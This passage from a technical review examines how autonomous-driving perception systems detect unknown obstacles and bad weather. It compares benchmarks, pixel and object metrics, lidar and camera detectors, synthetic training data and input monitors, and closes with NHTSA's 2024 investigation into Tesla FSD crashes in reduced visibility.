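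Fishyscapes has two parts. One reuses 375 Lost and Found images, and the other, Fishyscapes Static, consists of street scenes with objects pasted in, much like the training images of many detectors. The basic classifier of Hölle and colleagues had an FPR95 of 1.2% on these pasted objects and 6.6% on the real ones in Lost and Found. Other differences between the two sets may contribute, but the gap is a good reason to distrust results on pasted objects.

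RoadAnomaly consists of 60 photographs from the web, showing wildlife, debris, abandoned tyres and construction machinery near vehicles. Nobody staged them for a detector test, but many were taken from a different height and angle than a car-mounted camera would have, so Shoeb and colleagues left the set out of their comparison.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) introduced a benchmark with two tracks. The Anomaly Track has 100 images, and any previously unseen object counts as an anomaly, wherever it is in the image. The Obstacle Track has 327 test images with 388 obstacles and scores only pixels on the road. Some of its images were taken at night or in snow. As *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) explains, the test labels are hidden and results go on a public leaderboard, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

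### Large gaps between methods and test sets

In October 2025, Nayal, Salloum and colleagues compared published results on RoadAnomaly in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models*. OoDDINO came first, with an AP of 95.2% and an FPR95 of 2.1%, followed by RbA with 90.3% and 4.9%. Their training-free method had an AP of 50.0% and an FPR95 of 61.6%. It sorts each image's pixels into five groups by their features and marks a group as unknown if the largest logit is low for over 30% of its pixels.

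That gap doesn't show that detectors need outliers in training. A nearest-neighbour method in the same comparison, also marked as training-free, had an AP of 85.6% and an FPR95 of 9.8%. PixOOD, which the comparison omits, models only the known classes and has an AP of 96.4% and an FPR95 of 4.3%.

The table combines figures from Hölle and colleagues, Shoeb and colleagues, and two other 2025 papers. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) adds an object detector to an existing method such as RbA and sets separate thresholds inside and outside the detector's boxes. The softmax result on RoadAnomaly comes from *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025). UNO is another method based on Mask2Former. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in per cent.

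| Method | Outliers in training | RoadAnomaly | Anomaly Track | Obstacle Track | Lost and Found NoKnown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OoDDINO with RbA | yes | 95.2 / 2.1 | 85.6 / 7.7 | 94.5 / 0.05 | – |
| UNO | yes | 85.5 / 7.4 | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 | – |
| RbA | yes | 85.4 / 6.9 | 94.5 / 4.6 | 95.1 / 0.1 | 79.3 / 22.6 |
| Likelihood ratio with evidence | yes | 93.0 / 4.8 | 94.2 / 5.8 | 91.1 / 0.2 | 80.9 / 1.2 |
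| Mask2Anomaly | yes | 79.7 / 13.5 | 88.7 / 14.6 | 93.2 / 0.2 | – |
| PixOOD | no | 96.4 / 4.3 | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 | 85.1 / 4.5 |
| Softmax | no | 20.6 / 68.4 | – | 15.7 / 16.6 | 30.1 / 33.2 |

The newer methods are far better than softmax, but their ranking depends on the test set. PixOOD has the highest AP on RoadAnomaly but an FPR95 of 54.3% on the Anomaly Track, which has similar content. RbA's result on RoadAnomaly is uncertain because three of the papers report 85.4%, while the October comparison reports 90.3%, possibly for a different version of the method.

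Hölle and colleagues claim the lowest average FPR95 over five test sets, 2.5%. They report an average of 3.5% for UNO, but the four UNO results in their table average 2.4%, lower than their method's 2.8% on the same four sets. Their method also does well on the fifth set, Lost and Found, for which they list no UNO result.

### Forty thousand false pixels

Even with an FPR95 of 2%, a detector would wrongly flag about 40,000 pixels in a frame from a two-megapixel camera, because nearly all of the frame's two million or so pixels are ordinary. If the frame contained an obstacle covering 480 pixels, only about one in 90 flagged pixels would belong to the obstacle.

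Whether the false pixels matter depends on where they are. They may do no harm in the treetops, but in the car's lane they could form one large phantom obstacle or 400 small ones of 100 pixels each, and the FPR95 would be the same either way.

Zheng and colleagues found that RbA flagged roadside plants and distant buildings and marked only part of some damaged tyres. They combined its scores with a mask of the road and used Segment Anything (SAM), a foundation model for outlining objects, to complete the shapes. FPR95 on RoadAnomaly fell from 6.9% to 4.0%. The Obstacle Track ignores everything outside the road, which avoids most off-road false alarms and is one reason its FPR95s are so low. A car isn't given the road's outline, so another network has to find it first, and that network can make mistakes.

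### Small obstacles at stopping distance

Pixel scores also give most weight to obstacles that are large or close. In an image 2,048 pixels wide with a 50-degree field of view, an object of width $w$ at distance $d$ is about $2{,}200\,w/d$ pixels wide. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 83 metres to stop, assuming one second to react and firm braking on a dry road.

| Distance | Pixels covered by a 20 cm box | Pixels covered by a 50 cm box |
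|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 310 | 1,940 |
| 50 m | 77 | 480 |
| 83 m | 28 | 176 |

In a score that pools pixels across images, the larger box at 25 metres counts as much as 11 such boxes at 83 metres, but at this speed a car has room to stop only for the distant ones.

Object-level measures count each obstacle once. An obstacle counts as found if the marked region overlaps it by more than some threshold, and a marked region with too little overlap with any obstacle counts as a false alarm. From the numbers found (TP), missed (FN) and falsely marked (FP), researchers compute

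$$F_1=\frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}}$$

and average it over several overlap thresholds. On the Obstacle Track, RbA has an AP of 95.1% but an average F1 of only 57.4%. If misses and false alarms were equally common, that would mean about 223 of the 388 obstacles found, 165 missed and 165 false alarms. Some of those misses would be obstacles that RbA noticed but outlined badly, which might still be enough for a car to brake.

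A method can do well on object measures and badly on pixel measures. A likelihood-ratio method based on SAM has the best average F1 on both sets that Shoeb and colleagues reviewed, 78.4% on the Obstacle Track and 72.6% on Lost and Found, but its FPR95 on Lost and Found is 100%. SAM outlines only the objects it is prompted for. If it misses a few obstacles that contain more than 5% of the obstacle pixels, the only threshold that catches 95% of those pixels may be one that flags the whole image.

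The object measures have problems too. The SegmentMeIfYouCan scoring removes marked regions smaller than 50 pixels, so a perfect outline of the 20 cm box at 83 metres would not count. The benchmark also sets each method's threshold using the correct answers, which a carmaker wouldn't have. Shoeb and colleagues warn that some methods work only within a narrow range of thresholds.

### Continuous video from a car

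A car's camera records the same obstacle in many frames as the car approaches. The Obstacle Track can't be used to check whether a detector follows an obstacle from frame to frame, partly because the labels don't distinguish individual obstacles, as *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) notes.

Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, ran 11 existing methods and two of their own on video sequences from cars. Nine of the existing methods process each frame separately, and two process several frames together. The better of the new methods, CC-SAM2, is based on SAM 2, the video version of SAM. The FPR95s of five methods, in per cent, were:

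| Method | Input | Lost and Found (Germany) | SOS (Germany) | LidarSOD (India) | AsRO (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | single frames | 56.1 | 20.1 | 27.1 | – |
| RbA | single frames | 94.4 | 7.7 | 86.4 | – |
| Mask2Anomaly | single frames | 22.8 | 25.1 | 46.4 | 64.6 |
| M2F-Video | two frames | 27.3 | 15.6 | 54.1 | 29.8 |
| CC-SAM2 | two frames | 6.2 | 3.7 | 25.6 | 3.9 |

CC-SAM2 had the lowest FPR95 on every set, but this may be due more to SAM 2's features than to the use of video. M2F-Video also processes two frames but did worse than Mask2Anomaly on two of the sets. On SOS, giving CC-SAM2 eight frames instead of two reduced its AP from 65% to 17%. The labelled frames were about a third of a second apart, and Rai and colleagues suspect that more frames would help if they were closer together.

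RbA's 94.4% is surprising because Shoeb and colleagues list 22.6% for it on the filtered Lost and Found, and Zheng and colleagues list 6.3% on the images that Fishyscapes reuses. Rai and colleagues retrained the method, so differences in training and in the choice of images may both contribute to the gap. The figures vary this much even though the obstacles in all three tests come from the same original dataset, so a carmaker couldn't rely on any one of them.

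AsRO is the most natural of the four sets. It shows traffic cones, poles, tricycles and dustbins on Chinese roads, in sequences averaging more than 1,000 frames. Each image has about nine million pixels, and obstacles cover roughly 0.02% of them. At its FPR95 of 3.9%, CC-SAM2 would flag about 360,000 ordinary pixels per frame along with about 1,700 obstacle pixels, a precision of 0.5%. Its average F1 was 0.5% on AsRO and 3.3% on LidarSOD, too low for usable obstacle detection despite its low pixel error rates. The best single-frame method reached 14.9% on LidarSOD.

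Rai and colleagues also measured how steadily each method marks an obstacle. They counted the obstacle pixels that a method flags in every frame of a sequence and combined this with a similar figure for the background. CC-SAM2 had the best score on Lost and Found, at 54%. On SOS it scored 43%, while a simple single-frame method based on the largest logit scored 60%.

The researchers don't report false alarms per kilometre or per hour, and those rates can't be calculated from their results. The 12,480 frames they kept for AsRO, out of about 143,000, all show an obstacle on the road, but a false alarm rate for driving has to be measured mostly on empty roads.

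That rate matters because a detector checks so many frames. At ten frames a second, false alarms in 1% of frames would add up to 360 an hour. If errors in different frames were independent, a car that braked only after three alarms in a row would brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. But a shadow or manhole cover that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the car would still brake unnecessarily about 29 times an hour. Waiting for three alarms would also delay the response to a real obstacle by 0.2 seconds, or 5.6 metres at 100 km/h.

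### Speed, response and better test data

Processing time adds to the delay. Zheng and colleagues measured 0.18 seconds per image for RbA and 0.37 seconds for the largest version of their own method, on a data-centre graphics processor. A car at 100 km/h travels about 5 and 10 metres in those times. The largest version processes fewer than three frames a second, which is slow for motorway driving, although Zheng and colleagues consider their method suitable for real-time use. Shoeb and colleagues regard the large version of RbA, with about 200 million parameters, as impractical for cars.

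They also find little research on what a car should do after a detection. Avoiding an animal, which may run, takes different manoeuvres from avoiding lost cargo, which usually stays still, but a mask labelled "unknown" doesn't distinguish between them.

Shoeb and colleagues consider the current benchmarks saturated and want new ones with moving and partly hidden obstacles, continuous video, and lidar and radar as well as cameras. Such data is hard to collect safely because researchers can't put obstacles in front of motorway traffic. This is partly why the existing scenes are simple.

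## Unknown road users in camera and lidar object detectors

Many driving systems also use an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. A segmentation network gives every pixel a score, so an unknown object always gets one, though it may be misleading. But an object detector can only score objects it has drawn a box around, and it may not draw one around an unknown object such as a kangaroo.

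### Missed objects and wrong labels

Many detectors pick out regions of an image that might contain an object and sort each into a known class or "background". During training, anything without a label counts as background. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that this teaches the detector to ignore objects outside the known classes. An unknown object may therefore get no box, or a box with a confident wrong label.

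Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) first stated the problem clearly in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*. They ran Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on an image of an elephant. The detector had been trained on 20 classes that didn't include elephants, and it labelled the elephant "cow" with a confidence of 0.96. The researchers argue that a background class can't prevent such errors because no training set can include examples of every other kind of object.

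Dhamija and colleagues hold that a detector should ignore unknown objects. That suits a program that searches photographs for cows, but a car that ignores a crate in its lane will hit it. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) instead requires detectors to mark unknown objects as unknown and to learn their classes once someone provides labels.

Most methods for doing this add an OOD score to the boxes that the detector has already drawn. Such a score can change "cow" to "unknown", but it can't create a missing box. Suppose a car meets 100 unknown objects, the detector draws boxes around 60 of them, and the score flags 90% of those boxes. The share caught is

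$$P(\text{box})\times P(\text{flag}\mid\text{box})=0.6\times 0.9=0.54$$

A detection rate calculated from boxes alone would be 90%, although the system caught only 54 of the 100 objects. Flagging every box would still catch only 60. The six objects with unflagged boxes are less of a worry than the 40 without boxes, because a car would probably still brake for an object it had mislabeled as a cow.

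Real detectors can find fewer than 60 in 100 unknown objects. Ilyas and colleagues tested a detector trained only on known classes, and counted an unknown object as found if the detector drew a box around it, whatever the label. It found 61% of the unknown objects in RoadAnomaly, 29% in Lost and Found and 25% in RoadObstacle. Even a perfect out-of-distribution score applied to this detector's boxes could therefore catch only 142 of the 557 obstacles in RoadObstacle.

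Common measures can hide this failure. One counts the unknown objects that a detector labels as known, and another measures how much unknown objects reduce its precision on known classes. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) argues that both measure performance on known objects. A detector that missed every unknown object would score perfectly on both. The paper also points out that it is unclear what should count as an object, since a car's tyre might count as one. Road tests avoid some of this difficulty by counting only things that a car might hit.

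### Painting unknown objects into street scenes

Ilyas and colleagues tried training detectors to draw the missing boxes. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got 90. They then used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to add these objects to real street scenes, either on empty road or in place of a known object.

The generator doesn't always paint the requested object. It may replace a car with another car instead of a penguin, which would teach the detector that cars are unknown objects. The researchers therefore checked the results with Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects named in a text prompt. It tightened the boxes and identified 1,307 cars that the generator had replaced with other cars. The final training set had 10,702 images with 15,604 painted objects, which the detectors learned as one extra class.

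The table compares this method, SynOE-OD, with the detector trained only on known classes and with VOS, an older method that creates artificial outliers among box features. VOS therefore trains the detector to label boxes but not to draw them around objects it would otherwise miss.

| Method | RoadObstacle: found, of 557 | False boxes | RoadAnomaly: found, of 731 | False boxes | Lost and Found: found, of 1,928 | False boxes |
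|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 142 | 144 | 445 | 6,772 | 553 | 3,932 |
| VOS | 16 | 17 | 291 | 2,359 | 334 | 921 |
| SynOE-OD | 474 | 471 | 419 | 1,222 | 1,245 | 2,565 |

SynOE-OD found 85% of the obstacles in RoadObstacle, compared with 3% for VOS. The comparison may be a little unfair to VOS, because a competing team trained it for this test. In RoadAnomaly, SynOE-OD found slightly fewer objects than the ordinary detector but drew less than a fifth as many false boxes. Some RoadAnomaly images show flocks of sheep, while no training image had more than three painted objects. In Lost and Found, SynOE-OD drew two false boxes for every obstacle it found.

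Twenty of the 90 painted object types also occur in the test sets, which could have given the detectors an unfair advantage. Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 and retrained the detectors. AP fell by at most 1.5 points for one detector. For another, it fell by 3.6 points on Lost and Found, but it fell by 4.1 points when they removed 20 unrelated types instead. The detectors seem to benefit more from variety than from having seen the object types in the test sets.

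Training on painted objects lowered the detector's AP on known classes from 40.8% to 38.8%. The largest loss was on bicycles, from 35.8% to 32.3%, which matters because a collision is much more dangerous for a cyclist than for someone in a car. Bicycles were rare in the training images, and the generator had painted over some of them. Buses were also rare, but the generator never replaced them, and their AP fell by only 0.7 points. Not painting over bicycles might therefore avoid much of the loss. Using a quarter of the painted objects gave most of the benefit with almost no loss of accuracy on the known classes.

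### Real objects in lidar scans

A lidar sensor measures distances with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Some researchers have tested lidar detectors by inserting simulated objects into real scans. Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, warn that the inserted points differ in brightness from the surrounding real points, which gives detectors the same kind of shortcut that pasted objects give them in camera images.

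Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, recorded real objects with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras, and labelled 70 sequences. Two show objects that were already on public roads, such as a bucket on a highway. For the other 68, the team placed objects such as chairs and surfboards on quiet roads while spotters watched for traffic. The car never went faster than 50 km/h.

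The benchmark scores only objects within 50 metres that have at least five lidar points. A car needs 83 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so the results don't cover the distances that matter most on a fast road.

A typical lidar scan has about 100,000 points, and only a few dozen belong to an unknown object. Nekrasov and colleagues adapted several camera methods to lidar, and all did badly. RbA, one of the better methods on road images, had an AP of 0.8%. In one scan, the network confidently labelled a chair "other vehicle". *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a network labelling an armchair as road. That mistake is more dangerous because a car would brake for a vehicle but drive over anything labelled road.

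Li, Xiang and colleagues' own method learns from artificial lumps. Software chooses a patch of road in a real scan, lifts part of it according to a smooth random pattern, and labels the lump as unknown. The network has $K$ outputs for the known classes and $K$ more for unknown objects. From these logits it computes

$$s(x)=\log\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{2K}e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)}}$$

The score is close to zero when the outputs for unknown objects are negligible, and rises as those outputs grow. The method then multiplies the score by a learned weight to correct for roads and buildings having far more points than bicycles.

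The lumps account for much of the improvement. On the STU validation set, training with them as the only outliers gave an AP of 67.1%, compared with 2.1% when the outliers were real but unlabelled objects from the training scans, such as rubbish bins and parking meters. Li, Xiang and colleagues think the second score is low because the real objects are too repetitive. The complete method, which uses both but treats the real ones as less reliable, reached 74.2%.

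The table shows results on the test set. An object counts as found if the marked region and the object overlap by more than half. The last column is calculated from the reported recall and F1 scores for objects.

| Method | AP, points | FPR95, points | Objects found | False objects per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 1.0% | 81.5% | 26.1% | about 2,300 |
| RbA | 0.8% | 100% | 24.0% | about 1,400 |
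| Ensemble of three | 5.2% | 58.1% | 16.8% | about 200 |
| Li, Xiang and colleagues | 61.3% | 3.3% | 25.6% | about 40 |

The new method has by far the best AP. It raises far fewer false alarms than the simple score based on the largest logit, but it finds no more objects. It misses three in four objects by this measure, though it may have marked part of some of them. On the validation set it found 50.5% of the objects, twice the share on the test set, so its performance on other roads is hard to predict.

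Li, Xiang and colleagues say their AP is more than ten times the previous best, but they are comparing it with the ensemble. Their results leave out an earlier method from the same group, *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

Some engineers would argue that a car can avoid hitting an object without identifying it. Laser pulses bounce off an armchair whether or not a network has a label for it. Software can divide the space around the car into small cells and mark each as free or occupied. The car can then stop for occupied cells in its lane, even if the object detector has drawn no box.

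This handles missing boxes well when the object is large, solid and close. It works less well for small obstacles, because the software has to separate their points from those of the road. Nekrasov and colleagues write that methods for removing the ground are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. Small obstacles are also harder to detect at a distance, because the gaps between lidar beams widen. If 128 beams are spread evenly over 45 degrees, neighbouring beams are about 31 cm apart in height at 50 metres and 51 cm apart at 83 metres, so an obstacle 20 cm high could fit between two of them.

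An occupied cell can also contain something harmless. A plastic bag blowing across the road reflects laser pulses too, and braking hard for it could cause a rear-end collision.

Taha and colleagues built a 3D detector around a similar idea. It labels each object as harmful or harmless according to its position, without naming it. An object is harmful if enough of it lies in a danger zone ahead of the car, which turns with the steering and has a length in metres of

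$$L=2v+d_{\min}$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $d_{\min}$ is a fixed safety distance. The network receives a camera image, a lidar scan, the speed and the steering angle, and learns which objects belong in the zone.

The network was trained and tested entirely in CARLA, a driving simulator. The test added 11 kinds of object that were missing from the training data, including a barrel, a hay bale and a shopping bag. The average precision (AP) for the harmful objects among these was 0.65, compared with 0.79 for harmful objects in the ordinary validation data. For the harmless ones it was 0.34, mainly because the network also drew boxes around pieces of background. Leaving those boxes out of the calculation raised the AP to 0.71 for harmful objects and 0.73 for harmless ones. The network can therefore detect some kinds of object it has never seen, at least in a simulator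 and after training on many other static objects.

The definition of the danger zone is too simple for fast roads, because the zone grows linearly with speed while braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 50 km/h, $2v$ is 28 metres, about a car's stopping distance. At 100 km/h, $2v$ is 56 metres but the stopping distance is 83, so $d_{\min}$ would have to make up the other 27 metres.

The label also does not depend on what the object is, so a shopping bag and a barrel in the same place are equally "harmful". Taha and colleagues acknowledge that real harm depends on the type of object as well, and they present the rule as a first step.

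Knowing what an object is also helps to predict its motion. A kangaroo three metres from the lane, jumping towards it at five metres per second, would reach it in 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 17 metres. Software can measure an unnamed object's speed from successive scans only after the object starts moving, whereas a driver who recognises a kangaroo can slow down earlier. Even a rough category such as "animal" would be more useful than "unknown". A wrong label could do harm here too, if the software calls the kangaroo a pedestrian and expects it to move at walking pace.

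### Hazards in dashcam videos

The COOOL (Challenge Of Out-Of-Label) benchmark includes hazards that move by themselves, unlike the chairs and surfboards in STU. It has more than 200 dashcam videos of real driving, with kangaroos, wild boars, blowing plastic bags and smoke on the road. *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the first contest, in which entrants had to work out when the driver reacted, identify the hazard and describe it in words.

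Duong and Gomez-Krämer (2025), in *Addressing Out-of-Label Hazard Detection in Dashcam Videos*, report the highest scores in the contest. They detected the driver's reaction from unusual changes in speed and sound, and combined several simple rules to identify the hazard. Picek, Cermak and Hanzl (2025) placed second with *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving*. They looked for sudden changes in how boxes and pixels moved, and identified the hazard by combining object classification with how close each object was to the car. Both entries seem to rely more on simple rules about traffic than on the OOD scores that most detection papers study.

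Winning the contest is weak evidence that a method would work in a driverless car. The driver's reaction is a helpful clue in a recording, but a driverless car has no driver. Picek and colleagues' method also works only if something has already drawn a box around the kangaroo. The benchmark focuses exclusively on hazards, according to COOOL's *Challenge Details*, so it can't measure how often a method would raise a false alarm in ordinary traffic.

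The second contest, 2COOOL, for a workshop in October 2025, added videos from two other collections, making about 700 in total. Some show no incident, so the contest can test for false alarms. Entrants have to decide whether a video contains a hazard or accident, estimate the time until it happens, name its type, list who is involved and rate the severity of any crash. A vision-language model then turns these answers into a short report. The organisers planned to score the reports by their overlap with reference descriptions and have experts rank the best ones.

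AlShami and colleagues want such systems to find valuable incidents in huge archives of driving data. That is useful for collecting training examples of rare hazards, but it is easier than driving because the system can process the whole clip before it gives a result. It might correctly report that a deer ran across the road without having detected the deer early enough to brake.

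## Night, bad weather and unfamiliar places

Weather and light change gradually, so they have no clear boundary like the one between objects that are on a model's list of classes and objects that aren't. Dusk turns into night over an hour, and drizzle can become a storm and ease again. The images change but the labels "car" and "road" still apply, so this is covariate shift. A good perception network should handle much of it, but an engineer has to decide at what point it no longer can.

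### How thick is too thick

Fog is the easiest case to put in numbers. In even fog, the contrast between an object and its background falls exponentially with distance. Visibility $V$ is by convention the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so the share left at distance $d$ is about

$$\frac{C(d)}{C_0}=e^{-3d/V}$$

At a car's stopping distances from 50 and 100 km/h, the contrast that remains is:

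| Visibility | At 28 m (50 km/h) | At 83 m (100 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 92% | 78% |
| 300 m | 76% | 44% |
| 150 m | 57% | 19% |
| 60 m | 25% | 2% |

The table does not show when fog becomes dangerous. Objects at the stopping distance of a car doing 50 km/h in 150-metre fog have more contrast than objects at the stopping distance of a car doing 100 km/h in 300-metre fog. A detector that uses only the image would rate the first car's situation as worse, because it has no information about speed. Networks also differ in how much contrast they need, so a safe limit for one may be wrong for another.

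The same difficulty affects test sets. Researchers who sort images into "clear" and "rain" have to decide where drizzle belongs. Leaving it out makes the detection rate look better than it would be on real roads, where cars encounter drizzle.

### Unusual images, blinded cameras and wrong outputs

A monitor for bad conditions could measure whether the image differs from the training images, whether the camera has lost information, or whether the perception network's output has become worse. Engineers often hope that one of these measurements can substitute for another.

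How unusual an image is does not always indicate how clearly the camera sees the scene or whether the network will make a mistake. A sunny street under fresh snow looks very different from the images used to train a network in summer, but the camera has a clear view of it. Low sun can wash out the car ahead on a familiar road, and the image may not even be unusual if the training images included plenty of glare. On an ordinary night street with a working camera, the network may still miss a pedestrian in dark clothes.

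When its camera is blinded, a car should slow down at once or hand over to the driver, whatever the network outputs. If the view is good but the image is unusual, the network's output needs checking, which is hard to do on the road because nobody has labelled the scene.

### Real fog, night, rain and snow

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well monitors detect unusual images in real bad weather. A pretrained network computes features for a whole camera image, and the monitor estimates how common such features are in the training data. Several of the best monitors made this estimate with a normalizing flow, the method that Lotfi and colleagues applied to brain scans.

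The weather images came from ACDC, a collection of street scenes in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. The researchers built the monitors from the Cityscapes training images and ACDC's clear-weather training images. Without the clear ACDC images, a monitor could have scored well by detecting ACDC's camera or streets rather than the weather.

The familiar test images were clear-weather scenes from both collections. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each monitor misses when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. It includes one version of each pretrained network, all with the flow, and also has results for synthetic weather.

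| Pretrained network | Light synthetic fog | Dense synthetic fog | Real fog | Synthetic rain | Real rain | Real night | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 36 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 35 | 2 | 4 |
| CLIP | 67 | 21 | 4 | 4 | 22 | 23 | 3 |
| DINO | 52 | 9 | 35 | 0 | 58 | 27 | 34 |
| DINOv2 | 83 | 54 | 46 | 35 | 58 | 31 | 28 |

The best monitors caught nearly all the snow and fog images, and the one based on Grounding DINO caught 98% of the night images. Rain was the hardest real condition for three of the four networks and nearly the hardest for the fourth, CLIP. Changing the statistical model from a flow to a mixture of Gaussians raised the share of real rain images that the Grounding DINO monitor missed from 35% to 60%.

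These rates somewhat overstate performance because Keser and colleagues compared many networks and statistical models and reported the best versions of each network. A carmaker would have to pick one monitor before knowing the weather, but by these results Grounding DINO would be a good choice for night and CLIP for rain.

The threshold also produces false alarms on 5% of clear images, so the car would have to combine many frames before reacting. Fog and darkness last long enough for that, but glare at a tunnel exit may last only two seconds, which would barely change a one-minute average.

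For a driving system, the main gap in these figures is that they cover only the first of the three signals. A detector that catches 98% of night images can distinguish night from day, but so can a clock or a light sensor. The detection rate doesn't show which night images cause the perception network to fail.

### Synthetic weather as a stand-in for real weather

Researchers like synthetic weather because they can add as much fog as they want to an ordinary labelled street image. Keser and colleagues used Foggy Cityscapes for fog, and synthetic rain and lens flare from BRAVO, a collection made for testing the reliability of driving networks. They also tested the same pretrained networks on ACDC, so their results can show whether performance in synthetic weather predicts performance in real weather.

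Good results on synthetic rain did not reliably carry over to real rain. Three of the eight network versions in the main results caught every synthetic rain image but missed 34%, 35% and 58% of the real ones. Across the eight versions with the flow, the rank correlation between results on synthetic and real rain is 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An engineer who chose a rain monitor by its synthetic results would therefore have done little better than choosing at random. For dense synthetic fog and real fog, the correlation is 0.60. Both figures are rough because they come from only eight versions.

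Synthetic rain was much easier to detect than real rain, but synthetic fog was harder for CLIP, which missed 21% of dense synthetic fog and only 4% of real fog. A carmaker therefore couldn't correct its synthetic results by subtracting a fixed margin.

Keser and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the gap between synthetic and real rain. BRAVO's synthetic images show drops on the camera lens, whereas ACDC's real ones show only the effects of rain on the surroundings, such as a wet road. The synthetic test is thus closer to a test of whether a detector notices a partly blinded camera, and would be useful for that, while the real one is closer to a test of whether it notices an unusual scene. The ACDC test also included clear images from a second collection among its familiar images, so realism may not explain the whole gap.

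As expected, the Grounding DINO monitor missed more images with light synthetic fog (36%) than with dense fog (none). A graded score should behave this way, provided that the light fog did not impair the perception network.

The older scores, which are computed from the driving network itself, gave very mixed results on synthetic weather. Keser and colleagues tested them with a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. The energy score had an AUROC of 0.49 on dense synthetic fog and 0.50 on synthetic rain, no better than guessing. GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, reached 0.98 on the fog and 0.99 on the rain. They compared these scores only on synthetic weather, and given the results above, GradNorm's 0.99 is weak evidence that it would detect real rain.

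Sun glare matters a great deal for cameras, but this test was also synthetic. With the flow, Grounding DINO missed 5% of the images with lens flare, CLIP missed 47% and DINOv2 missed 80%. The rain results give little reason to expect the same figures in real sunlight.

### German training, Indian roads

Keser and colleagues also tested their monitors on a change of country, from Germany to India. They built the monitors from Cityscapes alone and treated the Indian Driving Dataset as unfamiliar. Most of the monitors missed no Indian images, and the worst in the main results missed 26%. Most also flagged every image in the Obstacle Track, the set of road obstacles discussed earlier, some of which appear at night or in snow.

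The researchers attribute these near-perfect results to new objects and changed appearance occurring together, which makes the images more unusual. That is probably part of the reason, but the monitors had no ordinary images from India or the Obstacle Track to learn from, so they may have been able to recognise these sets by a different camera or image format alone. The ACDC test had partly removed this shortcut. A cleaner test of a change of country would use the same camera setup in both countries, as the nuScenes collection does in Boston and Singapore.

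Perfect detection would also be of little use in India. The monitor would raise alarms constantly, so a car that stopped at every alarm could not drive there, and the car could already identify the country from satellite navigation.

The score behind the alarm may still be useful, because it can rank Indian images by how unusual they are. Keser and colleagues tested this with three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. They kept the 75%, 50% or 25% of Indian images that the Grounding DINO monitor found most familiar and measured how well the networks labelled those. Their main measure was the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class $c$, it divides the correctly labelled pixels by all pixels that either the network or the correct answer assigns to the class:

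$$\text{IoU}_c=\frac{\text{TP}_c}{\text{TP}_c+\text{FP}_c+\text{FN}_c}$$

The mIoU is the average over the classes. The results, in per cent, were:

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

The alarms tracked lost accuracy for all three networks, even though the monitor had no access to any of them. Guérin and colleagues want a separate monitor for each network, but these results suggest that some images are hard for all three.

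The link between rejection and segmentation accuracy is weak, however. Discarding three-quarters of the images raised ResNet-50's mIoU by 5.8 points. If we treat mIoU as a simple average over images, which is only approximately correct, the rejected images scored about 41.7% and the accepted ones 49.4%, so the monitor rejected many images that the network segmented nearly as well as the accepted ones. The average share of each class's pixels that ResNet-50 labels correctly rose only from 62.8% to 65.2%. For the other two networks, the strictest filter did slightly worse than the middle one.

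Replacing the small MobileNetV3 with ResNet-101 raised mIoU by 11.6 points on the full set of Indian images, with no image refused. That is nearly three times the gain MobileNetV3 got from the strictest filter. A carmaker with spare computing power might do better to use it for a larger perception network than for this monitor, and training on images of Indian roads might be better still.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

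The second signal, a camera that has lost its view, is the subject of an American investigation into Tesla. The company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software is a driver-assistance system that can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to supervise it. FSD relies on cameras alone. In mid-2021 Tesla began to phase out the radar it had used alongside them, and it introduced software to detect when the camera images had become too poor. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), calls this software the degradation detection system.

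On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 2,410,002 Tesla vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that occurred after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly caused an injury. Tesla did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios (2024).

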